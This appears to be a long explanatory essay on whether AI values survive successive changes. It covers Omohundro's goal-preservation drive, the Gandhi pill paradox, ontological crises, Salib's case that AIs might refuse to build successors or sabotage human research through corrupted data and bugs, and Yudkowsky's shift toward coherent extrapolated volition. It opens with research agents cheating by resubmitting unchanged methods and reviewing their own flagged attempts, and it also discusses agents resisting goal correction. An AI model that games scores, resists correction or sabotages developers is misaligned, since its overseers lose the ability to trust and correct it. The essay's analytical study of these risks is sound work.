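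The gap was very small, since two points on the index amount to less than two months of progress at the recent rate. The early version had already received some training related to alignment. Sonnet 5 also used the audit's scores to choose among its attempts, and the final figure comes from the same audit, so it may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere. The experiment is good evidence that a model can reduce known faults in a slightly stronger one, but it doesn't show what would happen across a gap of 20 points.

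The agents sometimes cheated. In the main experiments, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two thirds of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the reviewer of the flagged attempts, so the count could be too low if it misses some kinds of cheating in its own behaviour.

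All of this works only if somebody has written a test for each fault. A more capable successor might have faults that were absent or too rare to notice in earlier models, and without tests for them the agents would have no score to improve. To forecast such faults, Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on past generations to predict the faults of generation N + 1 from what developers knew at generation N. Each generation would add only one new set of examples, and none would contain a fault that had not yet appeared in any model.

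## Gandhi and the pills: whether values survive a series of approved changes

Developers can test a new model for faults only if they know which changes from the old one count as faults. A mind that can change itself has a similar problem, and it can judge a change only by its present values.

The usual example is Mohandas Gandhi, who led India's non-violent resistance to British rule. Somebody offers him a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows that they would if he took it. He might be content with his new values after taking the pill, but he makes the choice using the values he has now.

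### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals in the same way. He described a system's goals with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher the more the system wants that outcome. Suppose an agent's present utility function is U, and it could change to a different one, V. It compares two expected values:

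E[U | its future self aims at U] and E[U | its future self aims at V].

Both are amounts of U, because the agent cares about U when it decides. If the two future selves are equally capable, the one that aims at U produces at least as much U as the other, since it picks whichever actions are best for U. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his talk on the paper, Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist's suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. By the agent's original values, having this new goal is worse than having none.

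Omohundro allowed three exceptions. The first two are unusual. A utility function might reward its own replacement, or it might be so large that the agent gains by deleting parts it doesn't expect to use. In the third, more realistic case, an agent may benefit from adding a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating hurts the agent too, and then letting its rivals see the change.

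The comparison also changes if one future self is more capable. A machine that rescues 1,000 old books a year could become one that rescues 10,000 but slightly prefers novels to histories. By its present values, it should probably accept the change. So an agent has a reason to preserve its values, but a large enough gain in capability can outweigh that reason.

### A million dollars a pill

Scott Alexander uses this weakness in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. His Gandhi can earn a million dollars by taking a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1 per cent. A man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's reluctance is still very unlikely to hurt anybody, and the money could save lives, so Gandhi accepts and then gets the same offer again.

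Suppose the original Gandhi thinks he can safely go down to 95 per cent. After five pills he has five million dollars and would like to stop, but the man who decides about the sixth pill is the 95 per cent Gandhi, who cares a little less about pacifism. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a drop of five points, then a Gandhi at level r accepts any level down to

r − 5.

The original Gandhi agrees to keep 95 per cent of his reluctance to kill, the Gandhi at 95 agrees to 90, and the Gandhi at 90 agrees to 85. After 20 rounds of five pills he has 100 million dollars and no reluctance to kill. Every Gandhi in the series approved the next, but the original would have rejected this outcome at once, as he would have rejected 90 per cent.

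Each Gandhi in this series judges his successor correctly, because he knows exactly what the next pill does. Better assessors help when errors accumulate over a chain of assessments, but here the problem is that each Gandhi measures the change from his own position. If they all measured it from the original Gandhi's position, the series would stop at 95.

The original Gandhi may foresee all this. Even one pill moves the limit, because a Gandhi at 99 percent would accept 94 percent. His choice is then between taking no pills and taking a hundred, so he should refuse the first. Scott Alexander finds this odd, since it means turning down a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly anyone would notice.

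His solution is to choose a stopping point in advance and attach a penalty to passing it. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills and give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The 95 per cent Gandhi would prefer to stop at 90, but he would then lose the possessions. This works only if the pills don't make him care less about what he would lose, and if he values it more than the 95 million dollars still on offer. The real Gandhi owned very little, so his possessions may not meet the second condition.

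The pills all push in one direction, but the changes across a series of successors might not. If each of 100 changes moves a value one point up or down at random, the value typically ends up about 10 points from where it started (the square root of 100), compared with 100 points if every change goes the same way. This drift is slower, but it still typically reaches the original's limit of five points after about 25 changes. Developers could watch for it by asking every new model the same questions about its values and comparing the answers with the first model's, not just the previous model's. But this would tell them little about situations the first model never had to consider.

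### Changes that nobody chose

Gandhi knows that the pill will change him, but an agent's values can also change when it learns something about the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, or ontology. If the agent adopts a better model that doesn't contain those things, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning. He calls this an ontological crisis.

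For example, programmers might give an agent the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the motion of atoms in classical physics. Then the agent learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly separate objects. It now has to work out what its old goal means in the new theory before it can act, even though it never chose to change that goal.

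De Blanc proposed a method for translating the goal and tried it on a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. A program searches for the translation between the two models under which each model's predictions best match the other's. The best translation it found matches the ends with the ends, the new second location with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle location corresponds about equally to the old second and third.

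The agent's goal survives because the corridor still has a right-hand end. But if the agent had wanted to stand in the old third location, the same translation would give the new fourth location a value of 1 and the new middle location a value of about 0.5. Whoever set that goal may have meant "one step from the right-hand end", which is now the fourth location, or "third from the left", which is now the middle one. These were the same place in the four-location corridor, so nobody had a reason to specify which they meant.

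A predecessor can't prevent such crises by writing its goal more carefully, because it doesn't yet have the concepts its successor will use. Defining the goal only by the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, would avoid the problem, but de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. Builders care about the world, and an agent might learn to control the signal instead of changing the world as they intended.

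Training can also produce a goal the trainers didn't intend. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had apparently come to value the keys themselves. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it could happen each time a predecessor trains a successor.

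### An agent that can edit its own goal

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an agent that can rewrite its utility function would leave it unchanged. They imagine a chess program that is rewarded for winning and submits its moves as text. Because of a bug, it can also submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the highest score, 1.

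Whether the program uses the command depends on how it calculates the value of the future. Suppose it averages half a point per step by playing chess and would earn nothing from chess after the change, because it would stop trying. Each step counts for nine tenths as much as the one before, so half a point per step is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 in total, and one point per step is worth 10.

| Type of agent | How it values the future | Keep playing | Rewrite the goal |
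|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming it will act as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present function, predicting how the change will affect its actions | 5 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses, and Everitt and colleagues proved that if it starts out choosing perfectly, every later version will also choose perfectly by the original utility function. It can still make harmless changes, for example to run faster. So to keep its goal, an agent must foresee what a change would do to its later behaviour and judge the result by its present goal.

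The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to successors. It assumes that an agent's changes to itself don't affect what it observes, which rules out cases where someone pays Gandhi to take a pill, or where rivals back down when they see that an agent has acquired a desire to retaliate. It also assumes that the agent already chooses perfectly, so no successor could be better at reaching the agent's goal. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the hardest case, in which a small change in values comes with a large gain in ability.

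*Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) reaches the opposite conclusion about machines that people design. Menezes uses the example of a puzzle in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. After n moves, a program's utility is 100 − n if the puzzle is solved and −n if it isn't. If the puzzle can be solved in two moves, the highest possible utility is 98. But a program that can edit its utility function could set its utility to infinity in every state, and would then have no reason to move another tile. Menezes argues that protecting the function would only delay this, since a superintelligence could defeat any safeguard that people designed.

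The weak step is comparing 98 with infinity, because the two numbers come from different utility functions. A program that spends one move on the rewrite and leaves the puzzle unsolved scores −1 by the original function. A realistic agent would therefore solve the puzzle, even if it could easily defeat the safeguard.

Menezes may still be right about some machines. His program is a hedonistic agent, meaning one built to maximise its utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning. Everitt and colleagues conclude that such an agent has an incentive to rewrite its goal. Designers would have to avoid that incentive deliberately.

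A realistic agent would protect its goal even if its designers had given it the wrong one, so it would resist their attempts to correct it. Everitt and colleagues add that if the designers meant the agent to learn its goal gradually, it might modify itself to stop learning, to protect the goal it started with.

### Whether an AI would refuse to build its successor

An agent that wants to preserve its goal may have a reason not to become more capable. Salib, a law professor, argues that an AI unable to verify its successor's values should fear the successor for the same reasons people fear superhuman AI. Many writers, by contrast, expect an AI that can improve itself to do so, since greater ability helps with almost any goal.

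He imagines an AI trained to make paper clips, AI1, that considers building a better one, AI2. If AI1 copies its own reward rule into AI2, each may get credit only for the clips it makes itself, and they will compete for metal. AI1 could avoid this by having both share one reward. But suppose AI1 always made clips by bending metal during training and came to value bending rather than paper clips. AI2, trained on the shared reward, discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. Although AI2 does better on the shared reward, it is a disaster by AI1's actual values.

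To copy its real goal directly, AI1 would first have to find that goal among the billions of numbers in its network, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Even if AI1 succeeded, the Löbian obstacle would rule out the simplest proof that AI2 could be trusted.

Salib turns this into a prediction. He argues that recognising the danger is easier than improving AI, which is easier than giving a successor the right values. Most people can follow the argument, few can advance AI, and nobody has solved the problem of values. If machines acquire the three abilities in the same order, an AI of roughly human level will understand the danger before it can remove it, and progress should pause there, "at least if AIs have their way". In the other orders he considers, an AI that could improve itself before it recognised the danger would do so for a while and then stop, and one that solved the problem of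 values first would never need to pause.

But an AI may have good reason to build a successor it can't verify. Suppose AI1 can make one tonne of bent metal alone. A successor that shared its values would make 100 tonnes, and one that didn't would make none. Building the successor then produces more metal on average if the chance of shared values is above 1 per cent. A more cautious AI, which considers 100 tonnes only 1.2 times as good as one, needs a chance above 1/1.2, or about 83 per cent. So Salib's conclusion depends on both how uncertain the AI is and how much it cares about large gains.

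An AI might also expect its developers to replace it soon. Salib mentions this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it could equally be a reason to gamble on a successor. If AI1 will be gone next year whatever it does, even a 20 per cent chance of a successor with its values is better than none.

Some improvements put an AI's values at little risk, such as running on faster hardware or making copies of itself that delete themselves after an hour's work. Salib replies that copies with a goal such as "maximise the metal that AI1 bends" could become rivals, and that a mind running at enormous speed might come to want different things. Both outcomes seem possible with millions of copies over many years, but much less plausible with one copy running for an hour. An AI could use several such cautious steps to get better at checking the risky ones.

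Refusals might not protect people either. If nine AIs in ten decline to build a successor and the tenth builds one, the next generation comes from the AI that cared least about preserving its values or had a goal simple enough to copy. Salib hopes that AIs could agree to hold back, because there may be only a few of them and they might be able to inspect one another's code. He suggests they could even slow human developers by corrupting data or adding bugs. But an AI willing to do that would already be deceiving the people in charge of it.

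Salib observed that GPT-4 could already explain why one AI might fear another. More capable models have followed it, and some of them help to train their successors. This suggests that a model which can state the argument won't necessarily act on it, but it isn't a fair test of Salib's prediction, because for now people decide whether to build the next model.

### Growth and drift

Value drift is a change in terminal values from one stage to the next that the first stage didn't intend. It can sometimes be an improvement, and most people wouldn't want to keep all the values they had at twenty. Someone who despised foreigners at that age and stopped after living among them has improved, although at twenty he didn't intend to change.

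*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, accepts that knowledge and maturity sometimes make people kinder. But a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined doesn't necessarily become kinder, and an AI might want to change itself in ways that people wouldn't like.

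The predecessor's approval doesn't prove that a change is growth, since Gandhi approves every pill. The successor's approval is even weaker evidence, because almost any agent prefers the values it already has. The murderous Gandhi would be as satisfied with his values as the peaceful Gandhi was with his.

We have more reason to call a change in values growth if it depends on evidence and argument. A million dollars gives Gandhi a reason to take the pill, but no reason to think killing is less bad than he had believed. The pill would work just as well whether or not his pacifism was mistaken. If he instead changed his mind after studying cases where force had prevented a massacre, he could explain the change to his earlier self, who could check the reasoning for errors.

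This test has limits when the successor is far more capable, because the successor may have good reasons that its predecessor can't follow, or bad ones that its predecessor finds convincing. If a slave owner in 1800 had known that his granddaughter would campaign against slavery, he would probably have called it corruption, and he might have rejected every argument she offered. People today rightly call it growth, but their values are much closer to hers than to his. If there are moral truths that a wiser mind is better at finding, a predecessor might do better to defer to its successor than to insist on being convinced.

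A predecessor can still use its present values to choose how it will change, without knowing what it will value afterward. A realistic agent with a fixed utility function would avoid anything likely to alter that function, including a good argument. But if Gandhi also cares about being right, he can refuse every pill and still read a book by someone who disagrees with him about violence, even though he can't know what he will think afterward.

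## Yudkowsky's case for letting the successor decide what is good, and his reversal

Yudkowsky argued in the debate that Hanson organised in 1998 that people should create a superintelligence and let it work out what is good. Gandhi, by contrast, still decides for himself whether the arguments are good when he reads a book that challenges his pacifism. Yudkowsky gave up the idea within a few years.

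### The 1998 argument

His argument had four steps:

1. People can't work out what is ultimately good.
2. A superintelligence would be better at working it out, more likely to be moved by the answer, and better able to act on it.
3. Creating a superintelligence is therefore the best aim for now, whatever the ultimate good turns out to be.
4. Any sound objection to this plan would also occur to the superintelligence, which would then change its behaviour or shut itself down.

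Yudkowsky accepted that the result might be terrible for people. If a superintelligence exterminated humanity, he wrote, it would have reasons that its victims would find compelling if they were intelligent enough. He also warned readers that his first loyalty was to the singularity rather than to humanity.

The fourth step works for objections about facts. If someone worries that a planned power station would poison a river, a superintelligence would presumably notice the danger too. But the step doesn't work for the objection that a superintelligence might not care what is good, because such a machine could fully understand the objection, agree with it, and still not change what it does.

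Yudkowsky acknowledged that his argument assumed questions of morality are questions of truth. He wrote that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality is instead arbitrary, depends on who is judging and comes from evolution rather than logic. He preferred the first view, partly because the truth has often turned out to be objective and contrary to what people expected.

He also thought it dangerous to give a machine fixed goals. A machine told to serve humans might count robots as humans, or decide that extermination is a kind of service. If a machine's goals rested only on reasoning, he expected a serious error to leave it with no goals, so it would stop, while a machine with fixed goals would keep going after its reasoning had failed.

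### What Vinge and Bostrom replied

Vinge wrote that he felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comments, and that this bias should make him careful in judging them. He noted that Yudkowsky had called the singularity both good and nearly inevitable. Many of the most successful ideologies have combined these two claims, whether or not they were true. The combination is persuasive because people who accept it have no reason to resist and little hope of succeeding if they do. Vinge added that both claims are sometimes true, so his point is a reason to examine each one separately rather than to reject them.

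Bostrom replied in the same debate that a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of making park benches. On a mailing list that December, he agreed that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but thought this knowledge would not necessarily move it to act. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and saw no reason why this should become impossible above some level of intelligence. He therefore wanted designers to build in strong moral drives, preferably ones that placed a great value on human survival.

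This objection is better than the one Yudkowsky anticipated, because it applies even if moral questions have true answers. A tobacco executive, for example, can know that selling cigarettes to children is wrong and do it anyway.

Yudkowsky (1998) called Bostrom's proposal "exactly the wrong answer" and asked him to define "human". If the definition was too rigid, he wrote, a machine devoted to human survival might keep people alive for billions of years and forbid them to change themselves even enough to relieve their boredom. He expected errors in a machine's first goals either to cancel out or to grow as it became more intelligent, and he trusted them to cancel out only if the machine was searching for correct answers. He gave imposed goals about a 1 per cent chance of leading to a paradise, and only if people either gave up increasing their own intelligence or accepted the same restrictions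 on their minds. He thought the second option would make the chance a hundred times smaller.

Yudkowsky's warning about definitions was sound, but it doesn't support his plan. If designers can't specify human survival correctly, they may also fail to specify a search for moral truth. He admitted that there would be a real problem if superintelligences were not bound by morality, and that he saw no way to find out except by trying. A failed trial could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

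### The premise he had not noticed

Yudkowsky later reconstructed an earlier version of the argument, from 1997, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. It was meant to work even for someone who doubted that life has any meaning. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility makes no difference to the decision. Let p be the chance that life has meaning, and let G be the value that a superintelligence would add if it does. Building one is then worth

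p × G + (1 − p) × 0,

which is positive however small p is, as long as it is above zero.

One fault Yudkowsky found in his argument was that it treated value as a kind of substance that outcomes contain. The argument works equally well if every outcome is worth 100, since only differences in value between outcomes affect a choice.

He had also assumed, without noticing, that "right" means whatever an argument could compel every possible mind to do. But if an argument made every intelligent mind want to count grains of sand, people would call that a strange fact about minds, and few would conclude that counting sand is a moral duty. Similarly, torture may be wrong even if no argument could persuade every possible machine to avoid it.

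*That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how Yudkowsky began to change his mind in 2000. It occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. Under his theory this was not an objection, because if nothing is right, then respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But those people would have a reason to oppose his project, and their opposition would delay it even if life did have meaning. He also felt he owed something to Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute and would presumably rather not die.

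This preference changes the calculation. If people would lose L, by their own standards, when there is no universal moral truth for the machine to find, then building it is worth

p × G − (1 − p) × L,

which is positive only if p is greater than L/(G + L). If the loss is nine times the gain, p has to be above 90 per cent. This supposes that G and L can be measured on the same scale, which is doubtful, but a loss that people care about is clearly not zero.

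Yudkowsky tried to design a backup morality for a machine that found no motives in pure logic. He thought he was fixing a small flaw in a nearly perfect theory, but the work made him think for the first time about how anyone would write a morality into a machine. According to *[SEQ RERUN] Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, a summary of another essay in the series, having this contingency plan let him slowly reconsider his other views. *My Naturalistic Awakening* adds that in 2001 he was still finding new justifications for the same plan, and never said outright that he had been wrong. By then, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he had turned to designing machines whose goals would be benevolent from the start.

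Yudkowsky wrote these accounts years later, and he warns that memory is unreliable and that he couldn't bear to reread his old work. But his 1998 comments confirm the main points, including his belief that a superintelligence would be motivated by moral truth.

By 2008 he also thought that his original search made no sense. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, he argues that someone with no starting point for deciding what is right, and no way to find one, could not distinguish "I don't know what is right" from "I don't know what is wakalixes". A machine told to look for the good would be in the same position if it had nothing to indicate what would count as finding it.

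### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a machine that would start from human minds and work out what people would want under better conditions. In the same essay, he called his old view a huge blunder that he had made at sixteen and did not recognise until he was twenty.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A follows his decision, while giving him box B follows what Yudkowsky calls his volition, what he would choose if he knew the facts.

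The machine would do the same for humanity as a whole. It would estimate what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It would act only where these imagined wishes agree, and leave options open where they don't.

For example, suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. The machine judges his decision by that belief. It predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so it doesn't count the murder as part of his volition.

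Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to that person. Fred would agree about the diamond immediately, so the distance is short. At medium distance, he would agree only after a lot of education and argument. At long distance, he would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Yudkowsky was willing to let a machine go beyond short distance, but he thought that people acting for a friend should not, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering with them for their own good.

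Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. He soon decided that rules of this kind should not constrain the machine at the start, because they could make it too hard for people to agree on better rules.

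Under this plan, a superintelligence still does most of the thinking. It predicts consequences, notices contradictions and imagines what people would say after centuries of argument. But it takes its standards from human minds, whereas Yudkowsky's 1998 machine was supposed to find them by reasoning alone. He intended the plan only as a first step. The machine could then replace its own procedure with whatever humanity turned out to want, or shut down if people would not want it to run.

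Yudkowsky tested the idea by asking what advice he would give to members of al-Qaeda who were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid ruining the future. Neither side would take advice to adopt the other's values, but both might accept advice to distrust their present opinions and look to what everyone would want if they knew more. He therefore thought he should follow that advice himself. The agreement is a little fragile, because each side may accept the procedure only because it expects the result to favor its own values. Yudkowsky imagined the terrorists hoping that everyone would turn to Islam if they knew more.

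### Who checks the result

The builders would still have to decide whether to switch the machine on. Yudkowsky considered letting them look at the future it predicted, or appointing one tolerant person as a "Last Judge", who would look and answer only yes or no.

Yudkowsky was unsure whether people in the past should be able to veto the future. Most Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including many who opposed slavery but could not accept marriage between black and white people. He thought a much better future would be bound to horrify us in some way too. A judge who rejects every future that horrifies them would therefore block moral progress, but one who makes allowances for that horror might approve a disaster.

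Yudkowsky's general rule was not to trust anything until you see that it works better than you do. Before starting a successor machine, its builders would have to confirm that it was much better than they were at checking whether such a machine works. The rule is sensible but hard to follow, because the builders have to measure a skill in which the machine is supposed to exceed them.

The proposal has a similar difficulty, because the later, wiser Fred is himself a more capable successor. A hunter-gatherer who studied for years until he could design an AI would have rejected many of his people's beliefs, and Yudkowsky asked whether today's Fred would even recognise his later self. At short distance, Fred can check what the machine says about his wishes by opening the box, but at long distance he cannot check its account of his wiser self, just as he could not judge a superintelligence with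 values of its own.

The LessWrong wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the idea: the machine would be extremely difficult to build, and human values might not converge. It also notes that Yudkowsky considered his essay on the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it. Muehlhauser and Helm later supported the general approach in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), recommending theories based on ideal preferences as a promising basis for machine ethics. Philosophers have proposed similar informed-preference theories of what is good for a single person.

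### Whether greater intelligence brings better values

In his 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers traced the disagreement to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that reason doesn't determine what we value, so a mind could be highly intelligent and rational and still want anything. Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral.

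Chalmers argued that if Kant was right, an intelligence explosion might lead to a "morality explosion". Successors might reject their predecessors' values as irrational. This would make it harder for people to determine the values of later systems, but those systems might have better values than people had tried to give them.

The argument from Kant to a safe successor has four steps. Greater intelligence must bring greater rationality, greater rationality must improve a mind's values, and the improved values must be moral. People who want to survive also need those moral values to favour keeping humans alive, which Yudkowsky did not take for granted in 1998. If an observer gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

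Chalmers also had doubts about this chain of reasoning. A system might be intelligent without being rational, or Kant might have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view but wasn't certain.

If Hume was right, a successor's intelligence is no evidence of whether its values are good, and its predecessors have to take care over what those values are. Its values could cause harm without being hostile. Chalmers gave the example of a system that values scientific progress but is indifferent to human existence, and he would not expect people to survive under it in the long run.

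### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom later called the view behind his park benches the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis shows how intelligent a mind is and the other shows what it wants, nearly every point on the graph is possible.

The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. It refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good values, but doesn't imply that a new machine will probably want something as odd as park benches.

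Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions rule out some combinations of intelligence and goals, but most remain possible.

A more serious objection is that being intelligent includes recognising that some goals are absurd. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Many people would call this irrational even if he planned his week brilliantly. A defender of the thesis can agree, but point out that skill at planning is what makes a machine powerful. A machine that excels at predicting and planning will be dangerous with the wrong goal, whether or not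 philosophers consider it fully rational.

Another objection is that the easiest way to make a generally intelligent machine may be to let it learn, and a machine that can learn almost any concept will also learn the concept of good. Today's language models learn from human writing, so they start with far more human moral ideas than a program written from nothing would have. This is a good reason to doubt that their values will be random. But as Bostrom said in 1998, a machine can learn what people call good without wanting it. Also, some of the writing that language models learn from is by cruel people.

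A 2015 Oxford University Press blog post defends Hume's side. It argues that superintelligence could come from programs designed for purposes as different as fighting wars, winning at chess and comforting lonely people, and that it is ridiculous to expect them all to have the same goals.

The variety of these programs is weaker evidence than it seems. A war program and a chess program would agree that 83 × 97 = 8,051 despite their different origins, and if moral questions have true answers, they might agree about those too. The post's argument succeeds only if two minds can accept all the same facts and still want different things. That does seem to be true of people, since two sisters can agree on every fact about a house and disagree about whether to sell it.

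### Whether careful thinkers would agree

Coherent extrapolated volition needs substantial agreement among people, though not among all possible minds. In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, humans meet aliens who eat their own children, who are conscious and suffer. Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* explains that the aliens approve of this practice on reflection and kept it when they became able to change. The story illustrates how a mind could examine its values thoroughly and keep ones that people find monstrous, although a story can't show that such a species is possible.

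Humans have much more in common with one another, so they are more likely to agree. In his essay series *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers whether a society with plenty of time and excellent advice would settle on the right values. In one essay, *Convergence and Compromise*, he and Fin Moorhouse argue that we shouldn't expect most people to discover what is right and also be moved by it. People might learn the moral facts, if there are any, and not care. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to reach the same conclusions, however carefully they think.

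MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about compromise. If one group wants to keep the Earth as it is and another wants to fill distant galaxies with happy beings, each can get nearly everything it wants without persuading the other. Two groups that want to use the same galaxies in incompatible ways can't both get nearly everything they want. Compromise also works badly if some groups can gain by threatening to create things that others hate.

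Compromise may be a more realistic hope than convergence, but it divides resources according to bargaining power. People who can't bargain, such as young children and anyone not yet born, depend on others to care about them. Yudkowsky's proposal has a related problem, because the programmers must choose whose wishes to count. He worried that following an infant's wishes might turn it into a very capable infant that never grows up, since it doesn't yet want to become an adult.

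### When a less able judge may defer

People sometimes have good reason to accept moral advice they can't fully assess. A new nurse may follow an experienced colleague's view about when to tell a patient bad news, having seen the colleague handle such conversations well. Such a track record is harder to establish for a machine, because moral questions have no agreed list of answers.

People's reactions to moral advice are a poor test of whether it is correct. Danica Dillion and colleagues found, in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), that Americans rated moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more trustworthy and correct than advice from the philosopher who writes *The New York Times*' ethics column. The advice was persuasive, and perhaps good, but the raters had no way to confirm that it was correct. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found,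 in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), that ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five. Its advice influenced readers' judgements, though most said they would have reached the same judgement without it.

Even an excellent record may not reveal an adviser's motives. Like the surgeon who cares only about her reputation, a machine whose only goal is to gain people's trust would give good advice wherever they can check it.

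Researchers could build a better record by testing machines on old questions. For example, they could train a machine only on texts written before 1800 and ask it about slavery. If it rejected slavery more firmly than most of its sources, that would be some evidence that it can improve on the morality it learned. The test reasonably assumes that we are right about slavery, but it can't measure progress beyond our own views.

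Independent checks help where there is no record. People can consult several advisers, as long as the advisers don't all have the same blind spot. They can also check parts of an argument themselves. For example, someone who can't judge a machine's whole case against a farming method may still be able to confirm that the animals are in pain.

Shared starting points matter because a machine's answer is useful only if it answers the question people asked. Chalmers expected machines based on human brains to keep roughly human values, whose faults we at least understand well. Those values could still change as the machines' circumstances changed, or if designers altered them. Two minds that share a starting point may also share its errors, so an adviser from the same tradition is easier to trust but less likely to notice that tradition's mistakes.

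Deference also has a drawback even when the advice is correct. Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that someone who accepts a moral claim on another person's word may not understand why it is true. Such a person might stop eating meat because a trusted adviser said it was wrong, and then not know whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too. A predecessor that defers on everything will need to ask about each new case, and will get worse at noticing bad advice.

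How much evidence people need before deferring to an adviser should also depend on what it asks them to do. Yudkowsky proposed that a warning from our distant future selves should carry more weight than an instruction from them. If they valued cheesecake enormously for reasons we couldn't understand, that might be a good reason not to destroy any cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill our lives with them. A government could reasonably delay a dam for a year because a reliable adviser objected, even if no official could follow the argument. It should demand much more evidence before flooding a valley on that adviser's word, because it couldn't bring the villages back. But delay isn't always safer. If the adviser objects to a vaccine during an epidemic, people may die while the government waits.

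## Judging a life one cannot live: Mill's competent judges and Paul's vampire

Perhaps the future selves who valued cheesecake so highly in Yudkowsky's example had acquired a new sense, and could taste something in it that we can't. No argument could then persuade us that they were right, because we would lack the experience. A successor's life might contain many such goods, and a predecessor has to decide how much weight to give them without having experienced any.

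### Mill's test

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed a way to compare two goods when some people know only one of them. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he held that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends. Critics called this view fit for pigs, and Mill replied that some kinds of pleasure are better than others. He held that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, regardless of any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If these judges disagree, the majority's verdict is final.

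Mill thought few people would agree to become an animal, even if promised every pleasure the animal could have. A person with greater abilities needs more to be happy and can probably suffer more, but would still not want to give those abilities up. Mill concluded that it is "better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied", and that if the pig disagrees, it does so because it knows only its own side of the question.

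Strictly, no human knows the pig's side either. People enjoy food and warmth, as pigs do, but nobody has followed a scent with a pig's sense of smell. Mill's judges know only some of a pig's pleasures, which is less than his test requires.

Mill's test usually favors the successor's judgment. Suppose surgeons rebuild a woman's brain so that she can follow a hundred melodies at once. She remembers ordinary music and prefers the new kind. By Mill's test she is a competent judge, unlike her friends, who know only ordinary music. But a machine built from scratch has never lived as a human, so it knows only its own side, like Mill's pig. The test therefore supports the judgment of a successor that used to be the predecessor much more than that of one that replaces it.

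The woman's verdict could also be biased. Mill considered people who love noble things when they are young and later become lazy and selfish. He did not count their choice against the higher pleasures, because he believed they had already lost the capacity to enjoy them. The woman could have lost a capacity too if the operation ruined her enjoyment of a single tune. Her friends could check whether a well-played song still moves her. Without such a check, a defender of Mill could dismiss any unwelcome verdict by claiming that the judge had lost a capacity.

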